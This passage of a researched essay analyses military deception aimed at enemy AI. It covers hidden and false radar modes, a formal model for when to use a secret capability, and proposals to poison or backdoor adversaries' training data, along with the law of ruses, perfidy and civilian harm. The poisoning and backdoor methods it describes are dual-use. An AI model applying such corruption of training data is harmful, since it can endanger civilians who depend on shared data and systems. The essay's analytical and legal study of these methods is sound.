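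Their earlier article gives one example of a capability worth hiding and one of a capability that could be revealed at less risk. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This disclosure was less risky because the intercept method wasn't unique and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures and encryption.

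By these tests, a state should usually conceal a reserve mode, because an enemy with a good recording may need only a new data file to recognise it. Concealing it probably weakens deterrence only a little. An enemy can already see the missile launchers and watch test firings, and it has reason to assume from the published American definition of reserve modes that American radars have some. Holmes notes that a force can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical details. For example, a missile crew could use an ordinary radar mode to shoot down a target in a public test.

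A false mode could do more harm to deterrence. If it makes a radar look easy to jam, the enemy may become more willing to attack. The deception might then help cause a war, even if it works in battle.

A force can also deceive an enemy about how a weapon works without making the weapon look weak. Green and Long report that the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that stealth was effective while feeding it misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth, but the false information may not have been the reason, since stealth aircraft are hard to counter even with accurate information. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 among its cases of weapons revealed selectively for strategic advantage. The aircraft's unveiling included the deceptive photograph described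 earlier.

### When a secret is worth using

The owner of a secret can use it now and probably lose it, or save it for something more important and risk losing it before it is used. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, found the same problem in double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedures. Switching a radar to a reserve mode is one such change.

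Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of getting into an enemy's computers. They call the secret a "resource" and describe it with these quantities:

- The stakes, *s*, are what the owner could gain by using the resource this year. The owner knows this year's stakes, but only the odds of each level in future years.
- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now. (It has nothing to do with stealth aircraft.)
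- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner leaves it unused.
- The discount, *w*, is the value today of a gain of one unit next year.

The owner chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let *p* be the chance of this happening in a given year, and *G* the average stakes when it does. The value of the resource, *V*, is then:

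*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the resource, gains *G* and may still have it afterwards. The second covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

In this example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, the discount is 0.9, and stealth is 0.1, so using the resource almost always reveals it. The table shows the resource's value at each threshold for high and moderate persistence.

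| Use at stakes of | Chance of use each year | Average stakes when used | Value if *P* = 0.9 | Value if *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100% | 3.5 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 or more | 83% | 4.0 | 4.22 | **3.92** |
| 3 or more | 67% | 4.5 | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| 4 or more | 50% | 5.0 | **4.55** | 3.42 |
| 5 or more | 33% | 5.5 | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 3.23 | 1.64 |

If the resource's persistence (its chance of lasting another year) is 0.9, the owner does best by waiting for stakes of 4 or more. If persistence is 0.5, the best threshold falls to 2.

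Using the resource now reduces its expected future value by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. With high persistence, that loss is 0.72 × 4.55, or about 3.3, so the resource is worth using on a roll of 4 but not on a roll of 3. With moderate persistence, the loss is only about 1.4.

In this example, waiting too long is a worse mistake than acting too soon. An owner with persistence of 0.9 who waits for a 6 loses 29 per cent of the best available value, while one who uses the resource at the first opportunity loses 15 per cent.

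The case for waiting is stronger if the stakes are usually low but occasionally enormous, as they are in international politics. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by changing the payoffs for die rolls of 1 to 6 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same discount and stealth, the best policy is to wait for a roll of at least 5 if persistence is 0.9, and at least 4 if it is 0.5. Major wars are rare and have very high stakes, so an owner that expects its reserve mode to stay secret has good reason to save it through smaller crises.

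Axelrod and Iliev think China used one resource too early. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production outside China. The cutoff was obvious, so its stealth was low. Its persistence was probably high, because China's dominance of the market would likely have lasted for years if China had done nothing. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev judge that its persistence was probably low, so its makers had reason to use it quickly. They assigned these properties after the events, so the cases illustrate their model but don't test it.

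### Radar modes that software can replace

Fast reprogramming lowers a reserve mode's stealth. If the enemy can record the mode in one battle and update its aircraft within hours, the mode is unlikely to surprise anyone a year later. That favours saving it for high stakes. But equipment that adapts in flight can work against signals that aren't in its library, so it may make an unused mode less valuable each year. This is similar to a fall in persistence, and it favours using the mode sooner.

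The calculation changes further if the owner can use software to replace a mode the enemy has learned. Suppose engineers have a 50 per cent chance of producing an equally good replacement by the following year. In the example with high persistence, effective stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and effective persistence from 0.9 to 0.95. The best threshold falls from 4 to 3, and the value rises from 4.55 to about 7.8. If the engineers could always replace a lost mode in time, the owner would have no reason to save one.

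Replacing a real radar mode is unlikely to be that easy. The antenna and transmitter limit what software can change, and each mode the enemy records may reveal more about the hardware that all the modes share. Engineers also have to test the new mode, and crews have to learn it, without letting the enemy intercept the signal.

### Poisoned data and retraining

For poisoned training data, persistence is the chance that the enemy's model will still make the intended mistake next year. Suppose the enemy retrains its model four times a year, and each retraining has a 20 per cent chance of removing the mistake. The chance that the mistake lasts a year is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. With the other values from the table, the deceiver should act when the stakes are 2 or more.

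Retraining on the same recordings doesn't remove the poison, but adding enough true ones can dilute it. In the earlier nearest-mean example, the classifier rarely mistook A for B once there were as many true recordings as false ones.

A radar's owner can prevent much of this dilution by not transmitting in the true mode. Someone who poisons a collection of online photographs usually can't control what other people post, so a large new batch of pictures could weaken the attack at any time. Poison from a radar may therefore last longer than poison in data from many independent sources.

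A misleading signal may also be harder to spot than a withheld mode, because a pilot is less likely to report the symbol for a harmless radar than the symbol for an unknown one. If the enemy doesn't notice the error, the deceiver can exploit it again, so the deception is worth using even when less is at stake.

But the deceiver usually can't tell whether the poison still works. The formula values a lost resource at zero, but relying on one can do harm. A missile crew that wrongly believes the enemy will misidentify its radar may keep transmitting until a missile hits it.

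### Where the timing model fits badly

To use the model, an owner needs numbers that it may have no good way to estimate. A University of Kent blog post, written a week after Axelrod and Iliev's paper appeared, objected that users have to guess some of the probabilities and measure things that can't be measured. Some evidence does exist for software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two web browsers were independently rediscovered over three years, which implies a persistence close to 1. A radar's owner would need similar figures for reserve modes, but an enemy that discovers such a mode has good reason to hide the discovery.

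False emissions fit the model particularly badly because their owner has to keep them up for years. Apart from the costs of training and testing, an owner can keep a hidden mode in reserve by doing nothing, but crews have to transmit a false mode regularly. One way to include this is to subtract a fixed amount each year from the expected gain, *pG*, in the formula. With persistence of 0.9, subtracting half a point lowers the best threshold from 4 to 3 and the value from 4.55 to 3.73.

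A die game in Axelrod's 1979 paper includes a cost of waiting. The best policy is to stop at a roll of 3 or more, which earns $8.25 on average, while holding out for a 6 loses $3 on average. These values match a game that charges $3.50 for each roll and pays $3 for each spot on the final one. A player who insists on a 6 needs six rolls on average and so spends $21 to win $18. Similarly, a force that maintains a false mode for decades, hoping to use it in the most important war, might spend more than the surprise is worth.

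Axelrod also assumes that the stakes don't depend on whether the owner uses the resource. This is wrong if secrecy weakens deterrence or a false radar mode encourages an attack, because deception then affects the chance of war as well as its outcome.

A false mode can be useful even in peacetime. In a note to the 1979 paper, Axelrod credits William R. Harris with the point that a country expecting a long peace has an incentive to use such a resource early, for instance to influence its rival's defence spending. If a false mode leads an enemy to spend years developing the wrong jammer, its owner has already benefited. Because this use is not confined to a single moment, the owner must decide each year whether the enemy's wasted spending, which it may not be able to see, is worth the cost of continuing to transmit.

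## Should armed forces do this to an enemy's AI?

Several military writers think armed forces should mislead or corrupt an enemy's AI, and some want them to start in peacetime. The methods they have in mind are very different. A force can change what its own radars transmit or how its own ships look and let the enemy record the result, or it can alter the enemy's data directly by entering its networks or recruiting someone who works there. Deception with a force's own equipment has a long history, and the law mostly allows it. Tampering with another state's data is closer to sabotage and raises the most serious objections.

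### Proposals to mislead an enemy's AI

Jacob Simpson, writing in 2020 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, discussed what militaries call a sensing grid, which is AI that combines intelligence from every source into one picture. Other AI uses that picture to predict the enemy's next move. Nobody has real data on a future war, so the designers have to rely heavily on simulations based on what their intelligence services believe. Simpson wants Australia to deceive its adversaries' intelligence services, so that the adversaries "poison their own data". If those services still reach accurate beliefs, he suggests inserting false data through a cyberattack.

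He expects the advantage to fade soon after fighting begins, because the system will learn from its mistakes. He may overestimate how fast that happens, since a classifier trained on many false recordings can need hundreds of genuine ones to recover. But if he is right, the deception is most useful to a side that can choose when the war starts.

A May 2022 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* argues for acting now, because rivals already train recognition systems on pictures of American ships and aircraft. If a model has learned that destroyers have grey hulls and container ships have black, blue or green ones, a repainted destroyer might pass for a container ship. The article recommends markings over the whole ship, to work against satellites as well as cameras at sea level. It also suggests removable structures that change a ship's outline, especially for use near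 foreign ports and intelligence ships.

Most of this is evasion, since it aims to fool a model that already exists, and using it early could make it fail. If the navy repaints its destroyers in peacetime, rivals will photograph the new paint, label the pictures correctly and retrain. Removable structures suit peacetime better, because a destroyer that always carried them in port would leave rivals with years of misleading pictures, and its crew could take them off in war.

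In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should directly corrupt the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia. This would be covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Planting bad data takes few resources, he argues, while finding and removing it takes many. He thinks the most effective method would be an engineer working secretly for the United States inside the enemy's AI programme, but that this would also be the hardest and riskiest.

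An insider could do things that a radar crew can't, such as change labels and check whether the poison worked. But someone with that much access could copy the model instead. American forces could then look for signals that the model already misreads, without altering anything that an auditor might find. Poisoning would give them more control over which mistake the model makes, but Conti doesn't show that the extra control is worth the risk.

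One of his arguments about recruitment is also weak. He cites a figure that more than 90 per cent of Chinese students who come to the United States for AI doctorates stay afterwards. That gives American intelligence many people to approach, but those who stay are not working in Chinese laboratories.

Simpson and Conti both hope that the enemy will lose trust in its AI and fall back on slower human judgement. This conflicts with exploiting a poisoned model, because an enemy that distrusts the model will check its answers. A planner has to decide whether they want the enemy to rely on the model or abandon it.

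### Chinese concepts and Chinese practice

Supporters of poisoning can point out that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is considering similar attacks. In November 2025, Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* described a Chinese concept, set out in the newspaper *PLA Daily* that May, for attacking an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power. Operations against data would include inserting corrupted examples and using coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another type, or even its engine vibration. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among the available techniques.

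Defense One reports more conventional practices. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units that weren't there. The other side, which had AI-assisted targeting, revealed its positions by firing at the decoys, and it lost more than half of its firing units. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from fake ones. Chinese companies also sell camouflage, radar reflectors and inflatable copies of radar vehicles.

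These examples concern deceiving sensors in battle, and none shows that China has poisoned anyone's training data. If Chinese units used their coatings whenever a foreign satellite passed in peacetime, they could put false examples into foreign data sets, but Defense One doesn't report that they do. China may have poisoned data in secret, but the Chinese writing is still a better reason to defend against poisoning than to copy it. American forces need to check where their data came from and test their models, as Defense One recommends, whether or not they poison China's data.

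### Is there a precedent?

Samuel White, who studies international law at the National University of Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that data poisoning lacks "any solid historical precedent". He regards it mainly as something done before a conflict. Poisoned data may have no effect for years, whereas ordinary sabotage damages something recognisable, such as a bridge or a fuel store, and the damage usually appears soon. When poisoned data does take effect, it may affect civilian systems as well as military ones because they share data.

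Armed forces have long acted in peacetime to leave an enemy with incomplete or wrong information when war came, so the delay, at least, is not new. Reserve modes, the noisy American submarine and the deceptive F-117 photograph are good precedents for withholding or disguising a signature, but weaker ones for planting a false example, because none of them involved transmitting a false radar mode.

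Tampering has precedents in peacetime sabotage. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, describe several in *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a 2024 post on Articles of War. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war materials in New York harbour. In the early 1980s, they write, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. The disaster is disputed, but the method closely resembles data poisoning because the victim chose to use the faulty product, the fault was hidden, and the harm was meant to come later.

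White's argument about shared data is stronger. A false radar signal mostly ends up in military collections, while a doctored picture posted online can end up in many civilian ones. Precedents also don't settle what the law allows. States' behaviour helps form customary law mainly when other states can see it and respond, but states hide most of this behaviour.

### The law on a force's own signals

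International radio rules seem at first to forbid a false radar mode. Jakhu's *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements* quotes a regulation of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, that bans all stations from transmitting "false or misleading signals". Another, in ITU's *Identification of stations*, bans transmissions with false or misleading identification.

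Article 48 of the ITU's constitution leaves member states free to run their military radio installations as they choose, though they should follow the rules on distress calls, harmful interference, types of emission and frequencies as far as possible. A missile radar that copied a ship's navigation radar could cause a legal problem if it interfered with real ships. The rules don't cover a force that only keeps a radar mode unused, because it transmits nothing in that mode.

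The main rules on deception in war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of war, and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that belief. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. In *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation*, Marchant contrasts this with Iraqi tanks in the Gulf War that approached with their turrets pointing backwards, then turned them to attack. That was a lawful ruse because reversed turrets are not a recognised sign of surrender.

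Reserve modes and most false modes are ruses. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) cites a manual on air and missile warfare that lists false electronic means of deceiving the enemy as an example of a ruse. Marchant quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who also allows misleading electronic signals and even changes to data in an enemy's computers.

Whether the deception is lawful may depend on what the missile radar is mistaken for. Suppose an enemy's classifier mislabels missile radar A as radar B, as in the earlier example. If B is an army's weather radar, this is a lawful ruse. If B is a merchant ship's navigation radar, a pilot may hold fire because the signal appears to come from a civilian ship. A missile crew that deliberately caused that error and used it to shoot the pilot down might have committed perfidy, since Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an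 example. A destroyer disguised as a container ship raises a similar question if it attacks while disguised, although the law of naval warfare has traditionally allowed warships more disguise.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the law refers to deceiving a human, because a machine only executes its programming. In 2026 he, White and Dora Velenczei took a broader view in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in Articles of War. They imagine a convoy that transmits humanitarian identification codes so that an enemy's AI withholds fire, and then launches armed drones. If that were lawful, they argue, an army would be at a disadvantage for building AI that respects medical convoys, and others would have a reason to make their systems ignore such signals.

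The disagreement matters less for a radar warning receiver, because the pilot who reads its display is deceived too. Intent is a bigger difficulty. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik and published in Articles of War, points out that soldiers may know that a pattern on their clothing stops an AI tank from shooting at them but not know why, and that the tank may have labelled them Red Cross staff. Similarly, a radar's owner may not know that its missile radar is being mistaken for a civilian one.

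### The law on tampering with another state's data

Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully poison the data behind China's AI research in peacetime. They think this is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the United Nations Charter generally prohibits. It could still be unlawful intervention, which requires coercion in matters that a state has the right to decide for itself. Whether the poisoning is coercive depends on its intended outcome. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions might be coercive, while a carefully limited operation might not be.

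The paper concludes that international law doesn't rule out poisoning an enemy's training data, but it doesn't recommend doing so. Governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without permission violates its sovereignty. If it does, the paper's conclusion is too lenient for operations that involve hacking.

William Boothby, a former senior Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026) that non-forceful steps to stop another state from using AI-enabled force against one's own are not in themselves a use of force. He assumes that these steps don't harm third countries. A radar crew that transmits a false mode can usually meet that condition, but someone who corrupts a widely shared data set may not.

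Different questions are unsettled once a war has begun. According to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, states still disagree about what counts as an "attack" in cyber operations and whether digital data counts as an object. If it doesn't, the rule against attacking civilian objects may not protect civilian data.

White says that Major Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, found a legal gap here. But in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Bobenrieth reports that a panel of experts concluded almost the opposite about AI-enabled cyber operations in war. They thought that existing law applies and that states need to follow it more carefully. For instance, a commander who uses an AI system must watch for signs that someone has poisoned its data. White may have had other work in mind, such as *US military legal doctrine and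 the emerging wartime cyber environment* (2024), in which Bobenrieth and Watts describe American legal guidance on cyber operations below the level of an attack as sparse.

The two views are also compatible, because White accepts that the law of war covers poisoning during a conflict. The gap he sees is in the period before one. He would fill it with the Martens Clause, an old provision that uses principles of humanity to protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. He admits that most lawyers apply the clause only to armed conflict and that it gives no detailed rules. But he suggests asking whether harm is foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system and whether anyone can undo the damage.

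By these tests, a false radar mode looks much better than a poisoned public data set. Civilians rarely depend on recordings of missile radars. The radar's owner could also correct the enemy's records at any time by transmitting the real mode, whereas someone who has poisoned a public data set can't recall the copies.

### Civilian harm from a misled weapon

A misled weapon may kill someone whom neither side meant to harm. Kwik imagines a vendor in an occupied town who hands out turtle figurines printed with a special pattern. The occupier's automatic guns mistake the turtles for rifles and shoot dozens of civilians. The story is fictional, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did print a turtle that a Google classifier identified as a rifle. Ruses can also redirect fire without AI. According to Kwik, false intelligence reports from Britain caused Germany to bomb civilian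 neighbourhoods by mistake in the Second World War, although Britain presumably only wanted the bombs to miss its military targets.

Kwik decides who is legally responsible by asking what harm the deceiver intended or could foresee. If the deceiver counts as the attacker, it must avoid targeting civilians, limit incidental harm and take precautions. The table applies his categories to radar using invented examples.

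| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the deceiver attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy overlooks the deceiver's forces | A missile radar passes for a harmless one | Usually not |
| The enemy fires on its own forces | The enemy's system labels its own radars hostile | Yes |
| The enemy fires on civilians | The enemy's system labels airport radars hostile | Yes, and unlawfully |
| The enemy wastes its fire on anything | The enemy's system labels many harmless signals hostile | Yes, if harm is foreseeable |
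| The enemy's system makes more errors of any kind | Many radars vary their signals until types overlap | Depends on how foreseeable harm is |

Most of the radar deceptions in earlier sections belong in the top row and add little direct risk to civilians. But a badly chosen false mode could endanger them. Suppose the nearest-mean classifier has recordings of missile radar A, half at its ordinary interval of 400 microseconds and half at a false one of 760. Its average for A is 580, close to radar B's 600, so the boundary lies at 590. The classifier would still recognise A at its wartime interval of 480, so the deception would not hide the missile. But the classifier would also mistake about 16 per cent of B's signals for A's. If B were a merchant ship's radar, this would endanger the ship.

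The enemy has a good chance of catching its AI mistaking a merchant ship's radar for a missile radar, because merchant ships transmit constantly and their signals would be in its tests. The opposite error could endanger ships too. If the enemy discovers in combat that it has been mistaking a missile radar's signal for a merchant ship's, it may stop trusting real merchant ships' signals, and pilots may shoot sooner. A missile radar that appears only as "unknown" gives the enemy less reason to distrust civilian signals, which is one reason to prefer withholding a mode to imitating a civilian radar.

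Conti would limit civilian harm by targeting only military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly military situations. But in Kwik's analysis, a backdoor is the type of deception most likely to count as an attack, because the poisoner controls when the error happens. Other poisoning is less likely to count, because the poisoner usually can't foresee how the enemy will use the model. A state that poisons data more precisely therefore takes on more legal responsibility, while a less precise method may leave it with fewer duties and civilians with less protection. A deceiver must take care to spare civilians even if it doesn't count as the attacker, and the weapon's user keeps its own duties in either case.

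Civilian deaths would also do political damage. Conti warns that an enemy whose poisoned system killed civilians might blame the United States, especially if it found evidence of tampering. The enemy might also keep using the damaged system. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether the deaths were caused by poisoning, poor training data or carelessness.

### Shared data and retaliation

Poisoned material can reach people far from any battlefield. *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes that militaries are adapting commercial AI models trained on public and private data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, explains that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, without breaking into anything. If an army posts doctored pictures of its vehicles for an enemy to find, a commercial developer may find them first and train a product on them,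 and the people who use that product may never see the pictures.

Physical attacks on shared systems are easy to notice. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* discusses Iranian strikes on Amazon's computing facilities in the Gulf region in March 2026, when military AI was increasingly using commercial services. By contrast, a company may keep selling a poisoned model because it doesn't know about the poisoning.

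Retaliation is a particular worry for the United States, which Conti considers especially vulnerable because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. He treats this as a reason to develop both attack and defence. Restraint might not protect American data, since rivals may poison it anyway. But a country that depends heavily on shared data has more to lose if poisoning becomes normal, and weaker enemies can use cheap methods too. This argument is weak against reserve modes, since any state with radars can already keep them.

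### Misjudgement in a crisis

Hershkovitz warns that poison may lie dormant until a crisis, leaving defenders unsure whether they can trust a model just when they need it. Conti sees the resulting hesitation as a benefit. It might be useful in a battle, but a government that suddenly distrusts its warning system could assume that an attack is coming. Someone who finds poison in a military model during a crisis has reason to think the other side has been preparing for war, and can't easily tell whether those preparations were defensive.

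In one of Simpson's examples, an enemy's system might treat a sudden rise in Australian military transport flights as a sign of a coming attack. Australia could keep its flights below the level that would trigger a warning, or create false patterns of activity until the system classified abnormal activity as normal. Both methods would help to prepare a surprise attack. They could also hurt a government that wanted to show restraint, because a normal level of flights would not reassure an enemy that knew about these methods.

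No public case shows how a government would react to poisoned data in its warning system, so the size of the risk is unknown. A force could reduce it by limiting deception to the signatures of individual weapons and leaving the enemy's warning data alone, but it might not be able to keep the two kinds of data separate. Simpson's sensing grid uses intercepted radar signals, along with counts of flights and ship movements, to estimate whether an attack is coming. A false radar mode meant only to protect one missile system could therefore affect that estimate.
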